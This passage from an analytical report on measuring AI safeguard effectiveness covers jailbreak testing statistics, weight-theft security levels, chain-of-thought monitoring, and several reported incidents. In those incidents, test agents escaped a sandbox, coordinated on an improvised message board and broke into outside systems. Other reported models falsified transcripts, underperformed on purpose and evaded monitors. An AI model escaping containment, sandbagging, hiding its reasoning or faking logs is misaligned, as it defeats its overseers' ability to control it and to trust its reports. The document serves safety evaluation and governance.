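The most awkward gap in Anthropic's figure is that it doesn't measure the share of campaigns that succeed. A 60-day project would include 6 to 12 days on which a jailbreak was available. An attacker who needed advice nearly every day would make little progress, so the leak would be far below 10%. The leak would be close to 100% if the attacker could save up a few dozen questions and ask them all on the first day a jailbreak was available, since this would delay the project by only a week or so. Anthropic assumes that novices need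 steady help over weeks or months, but says it is unsure whether they could instead get a usable plan quickly and carry it out alone.

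## How far misuse-safeguard tests can support a numerical target

Even if a developer counts whole attack campaigns and knows how much harm its model would do without safeguards, a launch test is only a sample of the attacks that people will try. Before comparing the result with a KCI threshold, the developer has to work out how much misuse could still get past the safeguards.

### What a clean test rules out

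The best possible test result is that no attack succeeds. Suppose the attacks are independent and each has the same chance *p* of getting through. The chance that the safeguards stop all *n* of them is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the chance of stopping 299 attacks in a row would be slightly less than 5%. A developer whose safeguards stop all 299 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1%.

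If no attack succeeds in *n* trials, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a success, and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one attack succeeds, the developer needs about 470 trials instead of 299 to support a 1% limit.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends safety benchmarks against the charge that they are close to worthless. The public benchmark AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, it probably complies with less than about 0.57% of similar prompts.

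Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a developer's estimate of the harm rate. If a developer thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 clean prompts should lower the probability it gives the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower that probability only to about 44%. A benchmark of this size therefore provides good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

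### One breach can serve every attacker

These figures assume independent trials, but attacks on a language model are rarely independent. Suppose testers combine 30 jailbreak methods with 100 questions, and the filter blocks all 3,000 prompts. If each method works either on every question or on none, the testers have effectively run only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the leak rate is then about 10% rather than 0.1%.

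In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per method and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 275, and the limit rises to 1.1%. The developer can't estimate *ρ* from a clean test, because nothing got through.

The reuse of jailbreaks after launch is a bigger problem. None of the 183 or so people who attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers beat them on all ten questions. If those people were a random sample of everyone who might try, the chance that any one person would succeed is probably below 1.6%. But at a rate of 1.6%, about 160 of 10,000 people would find a universal jailbreak, and only one of them would have to publish it for others to use it. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 people would have at most a 5% chance of finding one between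 them, the developer would need nearly 600,000 testers to try and fail.

Attackers look for the safeguards' weakest point, whereas a random sample measures average performance. Defences that looked strong on fixed sets of attacks have done much worse once attackers could study them and adapt.

A test with adaptive attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. In Kaur's illustrative case, a red team would beat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the safeguards are strong rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team instead beat strong safeguards 85% of the time, one failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

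A developer therefore needs to know how often its red team succeeds against safeguards of known quality. It could find out by having the team attack an older version of its safeguards that has a known weakness. It would also need several teams, because one team is likely to miss the same weaknesses each time.

### Differences between the test and real attacks

A test that finds no failures is evidence only about attacks like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no way to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's. The problem is harder for AI developers because attackers can change their requests after seeing which ones fail. Clymer and colleagues point out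 that attackers may also get the information they want by asking a question that looks harmless.

An average can hide large differences between requests. *Lumos* (2025), which sets out a way to certify language model systems, reports results for two small models on ten prompts, each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the median lower and upper limits on the chance of a safe answer were 77% and 100%, but on three of the ten prompts the upper limit was only 21%. A criminal who needed one of those three answers would usually get it.

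Testers may also be less informed or less patient than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers can get bored and stop looking for new attacks, so their hypothetical developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. If the developer describes its safeguards publicly only after the test, testers have less information than later attackers. A short test can also easily miss a weakness. If testers working at a steady rate would take an average of 500 hours to find a particular jailbreak, a 100-hour test would miss it 82% of the time.

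Graders make mistakes too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Most of these refusals came under the study's "fluent" attack, and most of those were for successful attacks. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard. An error of that size could make a developer appear to meet a 1% target while nearly a tenth of attacks succeeded, though it would matter little at the 74% success rate measured with no safeguard.

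Human testers can cause the opposite error, overstating how much a novice could get from the model. A tester who already knows the answer can tell when the model is wrong, but a novice could not. The tester might even put the answer in the prompt and get the model to repeat it, which Clymer and colleagues would forbid.

These differences also make results hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rely on low-validity measurements. Checking a KCI threshold is a comparison of this kind. If the risk model counts novices who get a usable plan, a test that counts rude or alarming answers can't show whether the developer has met its target.

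Finally, the system in the test may differs from the one that customers use. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to show that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones. This is harder to show when the safeguards have been repaired. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume that repairs work, although a bad repair can add a new fault of any size. Strictly, trials from before a repair are evidence only about the old version. A developer that patches each jailbreak its testers find therefore launches a version that has had less testing than the total number of trials suggests.

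A model may behave differently in a test than in deployment. Kaur notes that models can underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation. If a model were more careful whenever it recognised a test, the same bias would affect all the trials, and running more of them would add very little evidence.

### What engineers learned about very rare failures

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

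Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the faults recorded in one experimental program and estimated that the last fault that engineers had to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a period without failures is worth. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time *t* without failing, after running for *t*₀, is:

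*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack, so by this formula they had an even chance of withstanding 3,000 more. If 1,000 people had each attacked them for ten hours a week after launch, the chance of a first week without failure would have been 23%. This figure is rough because it assumes that attackers are equally skilled in every hour and ignores anything else Anthropic knew about its classifiers.

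Testing also has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time rose nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Developers who patch jailbreaks may see similarly diminishing returns.

A good track record adds only limited support. If a company's last four sets of safeguards had all met their targets, and an observer knew nothing else, the same kind of calculation would give the fifth set a five in six chance of meeting its target. Even that estimate assumes the fifth model is similar to the first four.

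A mathematical proof doesn't necessarily avoid the problem of sampling. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses, came with a formal guarantee against jailbreaks, which assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces it with a probability based on data from known attacks, which makes the guarantee more realistic but dependent on a sample.

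Engineers disagree on how pessimistic to be about quantifying software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

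Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. The reliability engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they need. By 2011, cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for deciding whether an output was correct.

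A developer can automatically send many thousands of prompts to an AI safeguard such as a filter, so sample size is often the easiest requirement to meet. It is much harder to show that the prompts resemble real attacks and that the grader scores the results correctly.

### Confidence in the rest of the argument

Each of these doubts concerns a separate claim, and a safety case needs all of its claims to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly such doubts add up. Its example comes from a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. One small part of that case is the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

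That part depends on seven judgements about the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim. To be 95% confident in the whole part, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each judgement. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult. When they tried lower values, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three main pieces of evidence, their more optimistic method gave an overall confidence of only 20%.

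The safeguards case from Clymer and colleagues has a similar structure. It depends on seven claims. Four are about the tests: the requests are representative, the tested safeguards match the deployed ones, the testers are good enough, and the model behaves normally during tests. The other three are that the estimates of the effect of bans, of current risk, and of risk over the following month are cautious. If the claims were independent and a developer were 95% confident in each, it would be only 70% confident in all seven.

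That calculation may be too harsh. The claims aren't really independent, since one competent team may get most of them right. The method also penalises thoroughness, because adding a claim always lowers the total, even when it improves the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several lines of evidence for one claim could raise confidence. They found the exercise more useful for improving a safety case than for producing a reliable number.

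Even so, the remaining doubt raises the average leak, just as the chance of an undiscovered jailbreak did in the earlier calculation. If a developer is 95% confident that the leak is at most 1%, and the safeguards might not work at all in the remaining cases, the average leak could be about 6%. At 70% confidence, it could be about 31%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating such doubt formally, since engineers can rarely be certain that a reliability claim is true. More trials will not help if the doubt is about whether the trials are relevant. The developer can reduce the 6% only with better evidence for its assumptions, or good reasons to think the safeguards would still stop some attacks if those assumptions were wrong.

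### What better tests can add

The best reason to think that numerical targets for safeguards are feasible is that safeguards may not need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft. In the earlier examples, they had to reduce risk by a factor of between 4 and 500, whereas Butler and Finelli were concerned with failure probabilities of one in a billion. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest", but such levels might be enough for safeguards.

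Measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards also helps, because this doesn't treat every prompt as a separate trial. But the developer still has to infer from a few testers how long other people would take.

Where the developer is unsure, it can make a pessimistic assumption, such as that the first person to find a jailbreak will publish it the same day. Each such assumption makes the claim safer but adds to the false alarms that Clymer and colleagues warn about.

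Using independent red teams removes some of the incentive to find nothing. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Outside reviewers can also question the assumptions in a safety case, which can't be done by running more trials.

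Bounties bring in more people and can continue after launch. But an unclaimed bounty may mean either that nobody has found a jailbreak or that criminals pay more for one. It is strong evidence that nobody has one only if someone with a working jailbreak would probably have come forward.

### The targets that tests can support

The number of trials a developer needs depends on its control target. In this table, each trial is a full 80-hour campaign by a different skilled tester, who is paid an assumed $100 an hour. The figures are for a developer that needs 95% confidence and sees no successful campaigns.

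| Required effectiveness | Largest leak | Clean campaigns needed | Tester hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 11 | 880 | $88,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 2,320 | $232,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 4,720 | $472,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 23,920 | $2.4 million |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 239,600 | $24 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these tests, but it would have more trouble finding 299 skilled testers who didn't all know the same methods, and it probably couldn't find 2,995. The hours for the 95% target happen to match the average estimate for the bounty on Anthropic's prototype, although its participants worked for much shorter periods.

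Current methods seem able to support targets of 75% to 90%, as long as the claim is narrow. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For a misuse safeguard, the developer would have to specify the attackers (such as novices working alone for two weeks), the kind of harm, and the version of the system.

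A developer that wants to claim its safeguards are 90% effective should probably test whether they are 95% effective. If it is 95% confident that the safeguards let through at most 5% of misuse, the expected leak is at most just under 10%, even if they stop nothing in the other 5% of cases. But that 95% confidence has to account for every assumption in the argument as well as sampling error, and few developers could honestly claim that much confidence today.

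Current tests cannot support a 99% target. The developer could perhaps run enough campaigns, but its total doubt about the requests, testers, graders and configuration would have to be below 1%, unless it could show that the safeguards would still stop most attacks if its assumptions about these were wrong. With seven independent claims, it would need about 99.9% confidence in each. For a 99.9% target, the sample would be too small and the assumptions too uncertain.

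These judgements assume a good test result, which many safeguards don't get. One reproducible universal jailbreak, like those AISI reportedly found for GPT-5.6, can be enough to show that a system misses a 90% target for anyone who can obtain the jailbreak, but a test that finds none can never prove that the system meets the target.

Tests are also good at detecting large differences between safeguards. With 300 attempts per safeguard, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* showed that a dedicated guard model cut the success rate of the paper's fluent attack from 74% to 3%, while five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. A developer can rely on such a result when choosing a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence of how much misuse would leak through in deployment, because real attackers would adapt to the guard model.

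The limits of testing also restrict which models a developer can justify releasing. If an unprotected model would cause one harmful event a year on average, safeguards that are 90% effective would leave a risk of about 9.5% a year, far above a 1% tolerance. The safeguards might be 99% effective, which would be enough to meet the tolerance, but the developer could not show this by testing alone.

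## Indicators for containment and for the model's own conduct

A developer can test a filter on thousands of prompts and count how many get past it. There are far fewer events to count when measuring containment, because nobody can stage thousands of thefts of a model's weights. If the risk is that an AI agent leaves its permitted environment, the agent may even be able to interfere with the measurement.

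### Five levels of security against theft

SaferAI took the security levels in its fictional pair from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In that report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation. Each level describes security that would probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
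|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

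The ransomware gang in SaferAI's risk model, with about ten members and $1 million, is a level 3 attacker.

The levels describe an outcome that a company can't observe until someone attacks it, so the RAND team also worked out what each level requires in practice. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and recommended preliminary benchmarks for the five levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

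The outside auditors whom Campos and colleagues require could check whether the company has the recommended measures, such as isolated storage for the weights. These inspections are practical, but they don't show that the measures work together. Mock attacks would test that, but they cost much more. Supporting a 5% limit takes 59 failed attempts in a row, which could cost $59 million at level 3. At level 5, a single realistic attempt could cost a billion dollars and would require what the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Auditors would probably have to rely on inspections and a few mock attacks.

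Even a correct grade doesn't give a probability of theft. "Usually stop" could mean stopping 80% of attempts or 95%. If five gangs made independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 67% in the first case and 23% in the second. The developer would also have to estimate how many gangs will try, and that number probably rises with the KRI, because a more capable model is more worth stealing. The value of a step up the scale also depends on who the likely thieves are. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may add little if they are all criminal gangs, but level 3 may offer little protection against a state.

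A yearly tolerance also suits theft poorly, because thieves keep their copy of the weights. A 5% chance of theft each year means a 14% chance over three years, and weights stolen in the first year can still cause harm in the third.

The scale covers only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 attack methods and proposes a separate set of five levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model, which someone can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. A company could protect its weights very well and still lose the knowledge that would let a rival build a similar model without safeguards.

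As of 2026, developers seem to treat RAND's security levels more as goals than as ratings of their current security. Google DeepMind recommends particular levels at its capability thresholds, and Anthropic defines its ASL-3 security by the attackers it should stop. No major developer appears to have published an outside audit that places its current security at a particular RAND level. The standard for level 5 is only in its first revision, so a claim to have reached it would be hard to check. Outsiders would mostly have to guess the value of a containment KCI for a leading model.

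### What developers believed about their test environments

In 2026, two leading developers learned that their test environments did not contain AI agents as they had believed.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the filters that protect its commercial products because they would have hidden what the models could do. Instead, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, which it had "tested and validated", according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, used that service to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

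Even if the validation was careful, it could show only that the sandbox withstood the attacks OpenAI's testers had thought of. OpenAI had put the agents in the sandbox to test how well they could find new attacks.

An internal team had already noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call responders decided not to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained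 access and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

A company-wide average KCI for monitoring might have looked satisfactory throughout, because OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It was not monitoring these evaluations in the same way, so the average would have hidden that some of its riskiest work had no such monitoring.

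OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, knew this. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

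Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, caused a breach, so a developer could have reported that 99.996% of its runs caused none. That figure depends as much on the models' behaviour as on the barrier. A run without a breach may mean only that the model never tried the open connection, and a more persistent model might have produced a far worse figure in the same environment. A containment KCI should therefore test the barrier directly, for instance by having people try every route out before a model goes in. Anthropic lists checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

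The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What OpenAI measured afterwards

After the breach, OpenAI tested the safeguards it had not been using. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

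These figures are much closer to a KCI than "tested and validated" is, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may not apply to a different kind of attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

The hundredfold reduction applies to each agent's tendency, while a tolerance would limit the chance of a breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. A hundredth of 700 is seven, and one agent was enough to start the board. But the agents recruited one another, so an attack that began with seven might never have grown. To estimate the chance of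 a breach from the reduction, OpenAI would need a model of how agents influence each other.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but their work did not assess how effective the safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI's new rules come close to a KRI-KCI pair. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must monitor its reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A capability level thus triggers required monitoring coverage and a response time, and an auditor could check both. The rules don't include a risk tolerance or an estimate of how often the monitor misses something.

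They also don't settle whether the capability test or the containment has to come first. Both companies switched off deployment safeguards to measure what their models could do, so the test environment had to be strong enough to contain the models before anyone knew how strong that was. A developer can avoid this only by forecasting the KRI and setting the containment target for the high end of the forecast. It would also have to do this for models it never plans to sell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models deployed externally but covers internal ones only "in some cases", and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release.

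### The share of a network that researchers understand

Containment limits what a model can access, while an assurance process would give evidence about what it will do with that access. SaferAI's suggested KCI for assurance is the share of a network that researchers can reverse-engineer and understand "beyond a certain faithfulness".

To reverse-engineer a component, researchers propose an explanation of what it does. They can then test the explanation by replacing the component with something that does only what the explanation describes, and checking how closely the network's behaviour matches the original. A closer match means a more faithful explanation. The KCI would be the percentage of components whose explanations pass this test, so a developer would have to decide how faithful an explanation must be to pass and what percentage of components must have one that does.

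No accepted value exists for either, partly because the percentage depends on how researchers divide up the network. The same findings could cover 80% of its large parts and 10% of its small ones. An explanation can also be faithful on the inputs that researchers tried and fail on others. If a behaviour depended on ten components in a row, explanations that each preserved 95% of what mattered might together preserve only 60%.

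The biggest obstacle is still the lack of a risk model that connects the percentage to harm. Nobody has shown how much less likely a model is to break into another company's network when researchers understand 70% of it instead of 60%. The difference would depend on whether the additional 10% is involved in that behaviour. Until someone can estimate that reduction in risk, any threshold would be arbitrary.

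### Monitoring what a model writes as it reasons

In the meantime, developers rely on a more accessible kind of evidence, the intermediate steps in a model's chain of thought. Many models write out these steps before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, can search this text for signs of misconduct. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized".

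This works only if the text reveals misconduct when it occurs, a property called monitorability. OpenAI presented reasoning monitors as a central part of its response to the breach. Eight days later, on September 3, 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

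The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* describes two kinds of test that OpenAI ran. In one, OpenAI did not interfere with the signals the model gave the monitor. In the other, it tried to get the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It also says that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

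Astra's greater control over what it writes may be part of the explanation. Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard could supply the threshold that assurance KCIs lack.

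OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. A safety case for a training run would have to be made before the model exists, so its evidence would have to come from smaller or older models. OpenAI was already gathering such evidence in August, when it held back its largest planned run and studied smaller ones. But a new model can fail in ways that earlier ones did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that existing evaluations had not captured.

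### When the model affects its own measurements

SaferAI's pairing treats the KRI and the KCI as separate measurements. This is reasonable when the threat is a ransomware gang, which has no influence over the developer's tests, but much less so when the threat is the model itself, because the same model ability can distort both measurements.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a capability test lowers its KRI, and the developer may then conclude that the model needs only weak safeguards. A model that can keep its reasoning free of warning signs raises the KCI, because the monitor seems to catch nearly everything. The technology site Sify reports that when researchers instructed Astra to do so, it could sometimes underperform on evaluations without detection and evade internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks.

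Suppose a developer's tests suggest 0.2 harmful events a year without safeguards and a leak fraction of 5%, for a yearly risk of 1%. The developer admits a 10% chance that the true rate is ten times higher and a 10% chance that the true leak is ten times higher. If the two errors are independent, the average risk is about 3.2% a year. If one hidden ability causes both, so that they always occur together, it is about 7.2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

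The records can be unreliable too. METR estimates that agents falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts it studied, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different things, since a log can accurately record a false output.

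Independent investigators can't easily avoid relying on the model they are investigating. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and too little time to read them. It delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but "cannot rule out" that it presented a misleading picture.

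A developer can reduce this dependence by using evidence that the model cannot influence. People can test a sandbox before any agent enters it, and a separate system can store the logs where no agent can reach them. Investigators can repeat an analysis with another company's model, though it might share some of the same faults. Instructing a model to evade its monitor also helps, because success proves that the monitor is inadequate. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may have held back. Astra's poor results are therefore stronger evidence than good ones would have been.

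## Loss of safeguard effectiveness after deployment and repeated verification

Even an accurate measurement of a safeguard's effectiveness goes out of date. A developer can meet its control target at launch and miss it six months later, either because the safeguards have become less effective or because the model now needs better ones.

Suppose a model would cause an average of 0.1 harmful events a year without safeguards. To stay within a tolerance of 1% a year, its safeguards must be about 90% effective. If someone publishes a jailbreak that doubles the share of harmful events that the safeguards miss, effectiveness falls to 80% while the KCI threshold stays at 90%. If instead a new hacking tool doubles the harm the model could do, the safeguards are still 90% effective, but the threshold rises to 95%. Either change would double the yearly risk to about 2%, and both together would bring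 it to about 4%.

Retesting the safeguards would reveal the jailbreak but not the effect of the tool. The developer can only detect the tool's effect by repeating its capability tests with the new tool or watching what criminals are doing with it.

### How safeguards get worse

The most obvious way safeguards become less effective is that someone finds and shares a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues point out that this person may not want to harm anyone.

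A developer may also lower its KCI by putting a new model behind an old monitor, even if it doesn't change any safeguard. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in a public competition. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, because the attacker and the model may be able to converse in a code that a weaker monitor can't read.

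New settings can also change how well safeguards work. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but does more computation in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for one as good evidence about the other, with separate tests where the setting might change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a reassessment of models that the company changed after launch while keeping the same safeguards. OpenAI tested capabilities at the highest reasoning setting, to get an upper limit, but tested safety at the lowest, because that covers most use. Testing safety at the lowest setting is a reasonable way to find out what ordinary users experience, but an attacker can choose the setting, so a KCI should be measured at the setting with the weakest protection.

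Some products also depend on another model's safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A change to Opus 4.8 could therefore affect how well Fable 5 is safeguarded.

### Why the required level rises

A finished model can become more useful to criminals when someone builds a better scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and divide a task into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The difference has since shrunk, and AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show their effect.

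More criminals would also raise the required safeguard effectiveness. With 15 ransomware gangs instead of the roughly ten in SaferAI's model, and all else equal, harmful events would be 50% more frequent and the required effectiveness would rise from 90% to about 93%. No test of the AI model would detect this change, so the developer needs external risk indicators, such as the number of criminal groups known to use language models, the black-market price of a jailbreak, or the abilities of freely available models.

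External indicators are noisy. Reported attacks can increase because victims have become more willing to report them, and careful criminals don't appear in the figures. If an indicator changes suddenly, a developer would do better to redo its risk estimate than to put the new number straight into the formula.

The required level can also fall, but the recent trend in AI hacking ability suggests it will rise. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Its next estimate was about half that, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI doesn't know whether these two models are exceptions. The figures compare successive models, so they don't show that any one model becomes more dangerous with age. They do suggest that developers have less time to prepare safeguards for their next models than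 they might have assumed in 2025.

### The proof-test formula

Plant engineers have a simple way to calculate how often to test a safety device whose faults stay hidden. Suppose a shutdown valve fails at an average rate of *f* times a month and engineers test it every *t* months. A fault can occur at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. If repairs then take *d* months, the share of time for which the valve doesn't work, its unavailability, is about:

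*f* × *t*/2 + *f* × *d*

The approximation holds as long as the valve rarely fails more than once between tests.

For an AI safeguard, a failure would be a serious break, such as a universal jailbreak that attackers can obtain. If a break occurs every ten months and the developer tests monthly, each break goes undetected for half a month on average, so the safeguards are down about 5% of the time, not counting repair time. Reducing this to 1% would require testing about every six days.

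Repair time makes the target harder to reach. If each repair took three days, or a tenth of a month, repairs alone would account for the whole 1%, and the developer would miss the target however often it tested. If it cut repairs to one day, it could meet the target by testing every four days.

Even brief safeguard failures can account for most of the risk. Suppose safeguards let through 1% of the pre-safeguard risk when they work and all of it when they don't. If they are unavailable 5% of the time, they let through about 6% on average. If the unguarded model would cause one harmful event a year, the yearly risk is then almost 6%, even though the launch test correctly measured 1% getting through. Anthropic's forecast for Claude Opus 4, that strong public jailbreaks would be available at most one day in five to ten, is also an estimate of unavailability, at up to 10–20%.

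### Where the formula fails under attack

Testing a safeguard is less conclusive than testing a valve, because a red team finds only the jailbreaks it thinks of. If each monthly test had an independent 80% chance of finding a break, unavailability in the example would rise from 5% to 7.5%. But if the testers always missed the same fifth of jailbreaks, those breaks would last until somebody else exposed them or the developer retired the model. Over a year's deployment, unavailability would be about 15%. Most of that would come from breaks the tests can't find, so testing more often would barely help.

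The formula also does not account for how attackers react. If news of a jailbreak led criminals to make ten times as many attempts on days when the safeguards were broken, about a third of all attempts would fall on those days, even with an unavailability of only 5%. Attackers could also exploit a regular testing schedule. Someone who used a new jailbreak the day after a monthly test would have almost a month before the next one, instead of the two weeks the formula assumes. Testing at irregular times would reduce this advantage.

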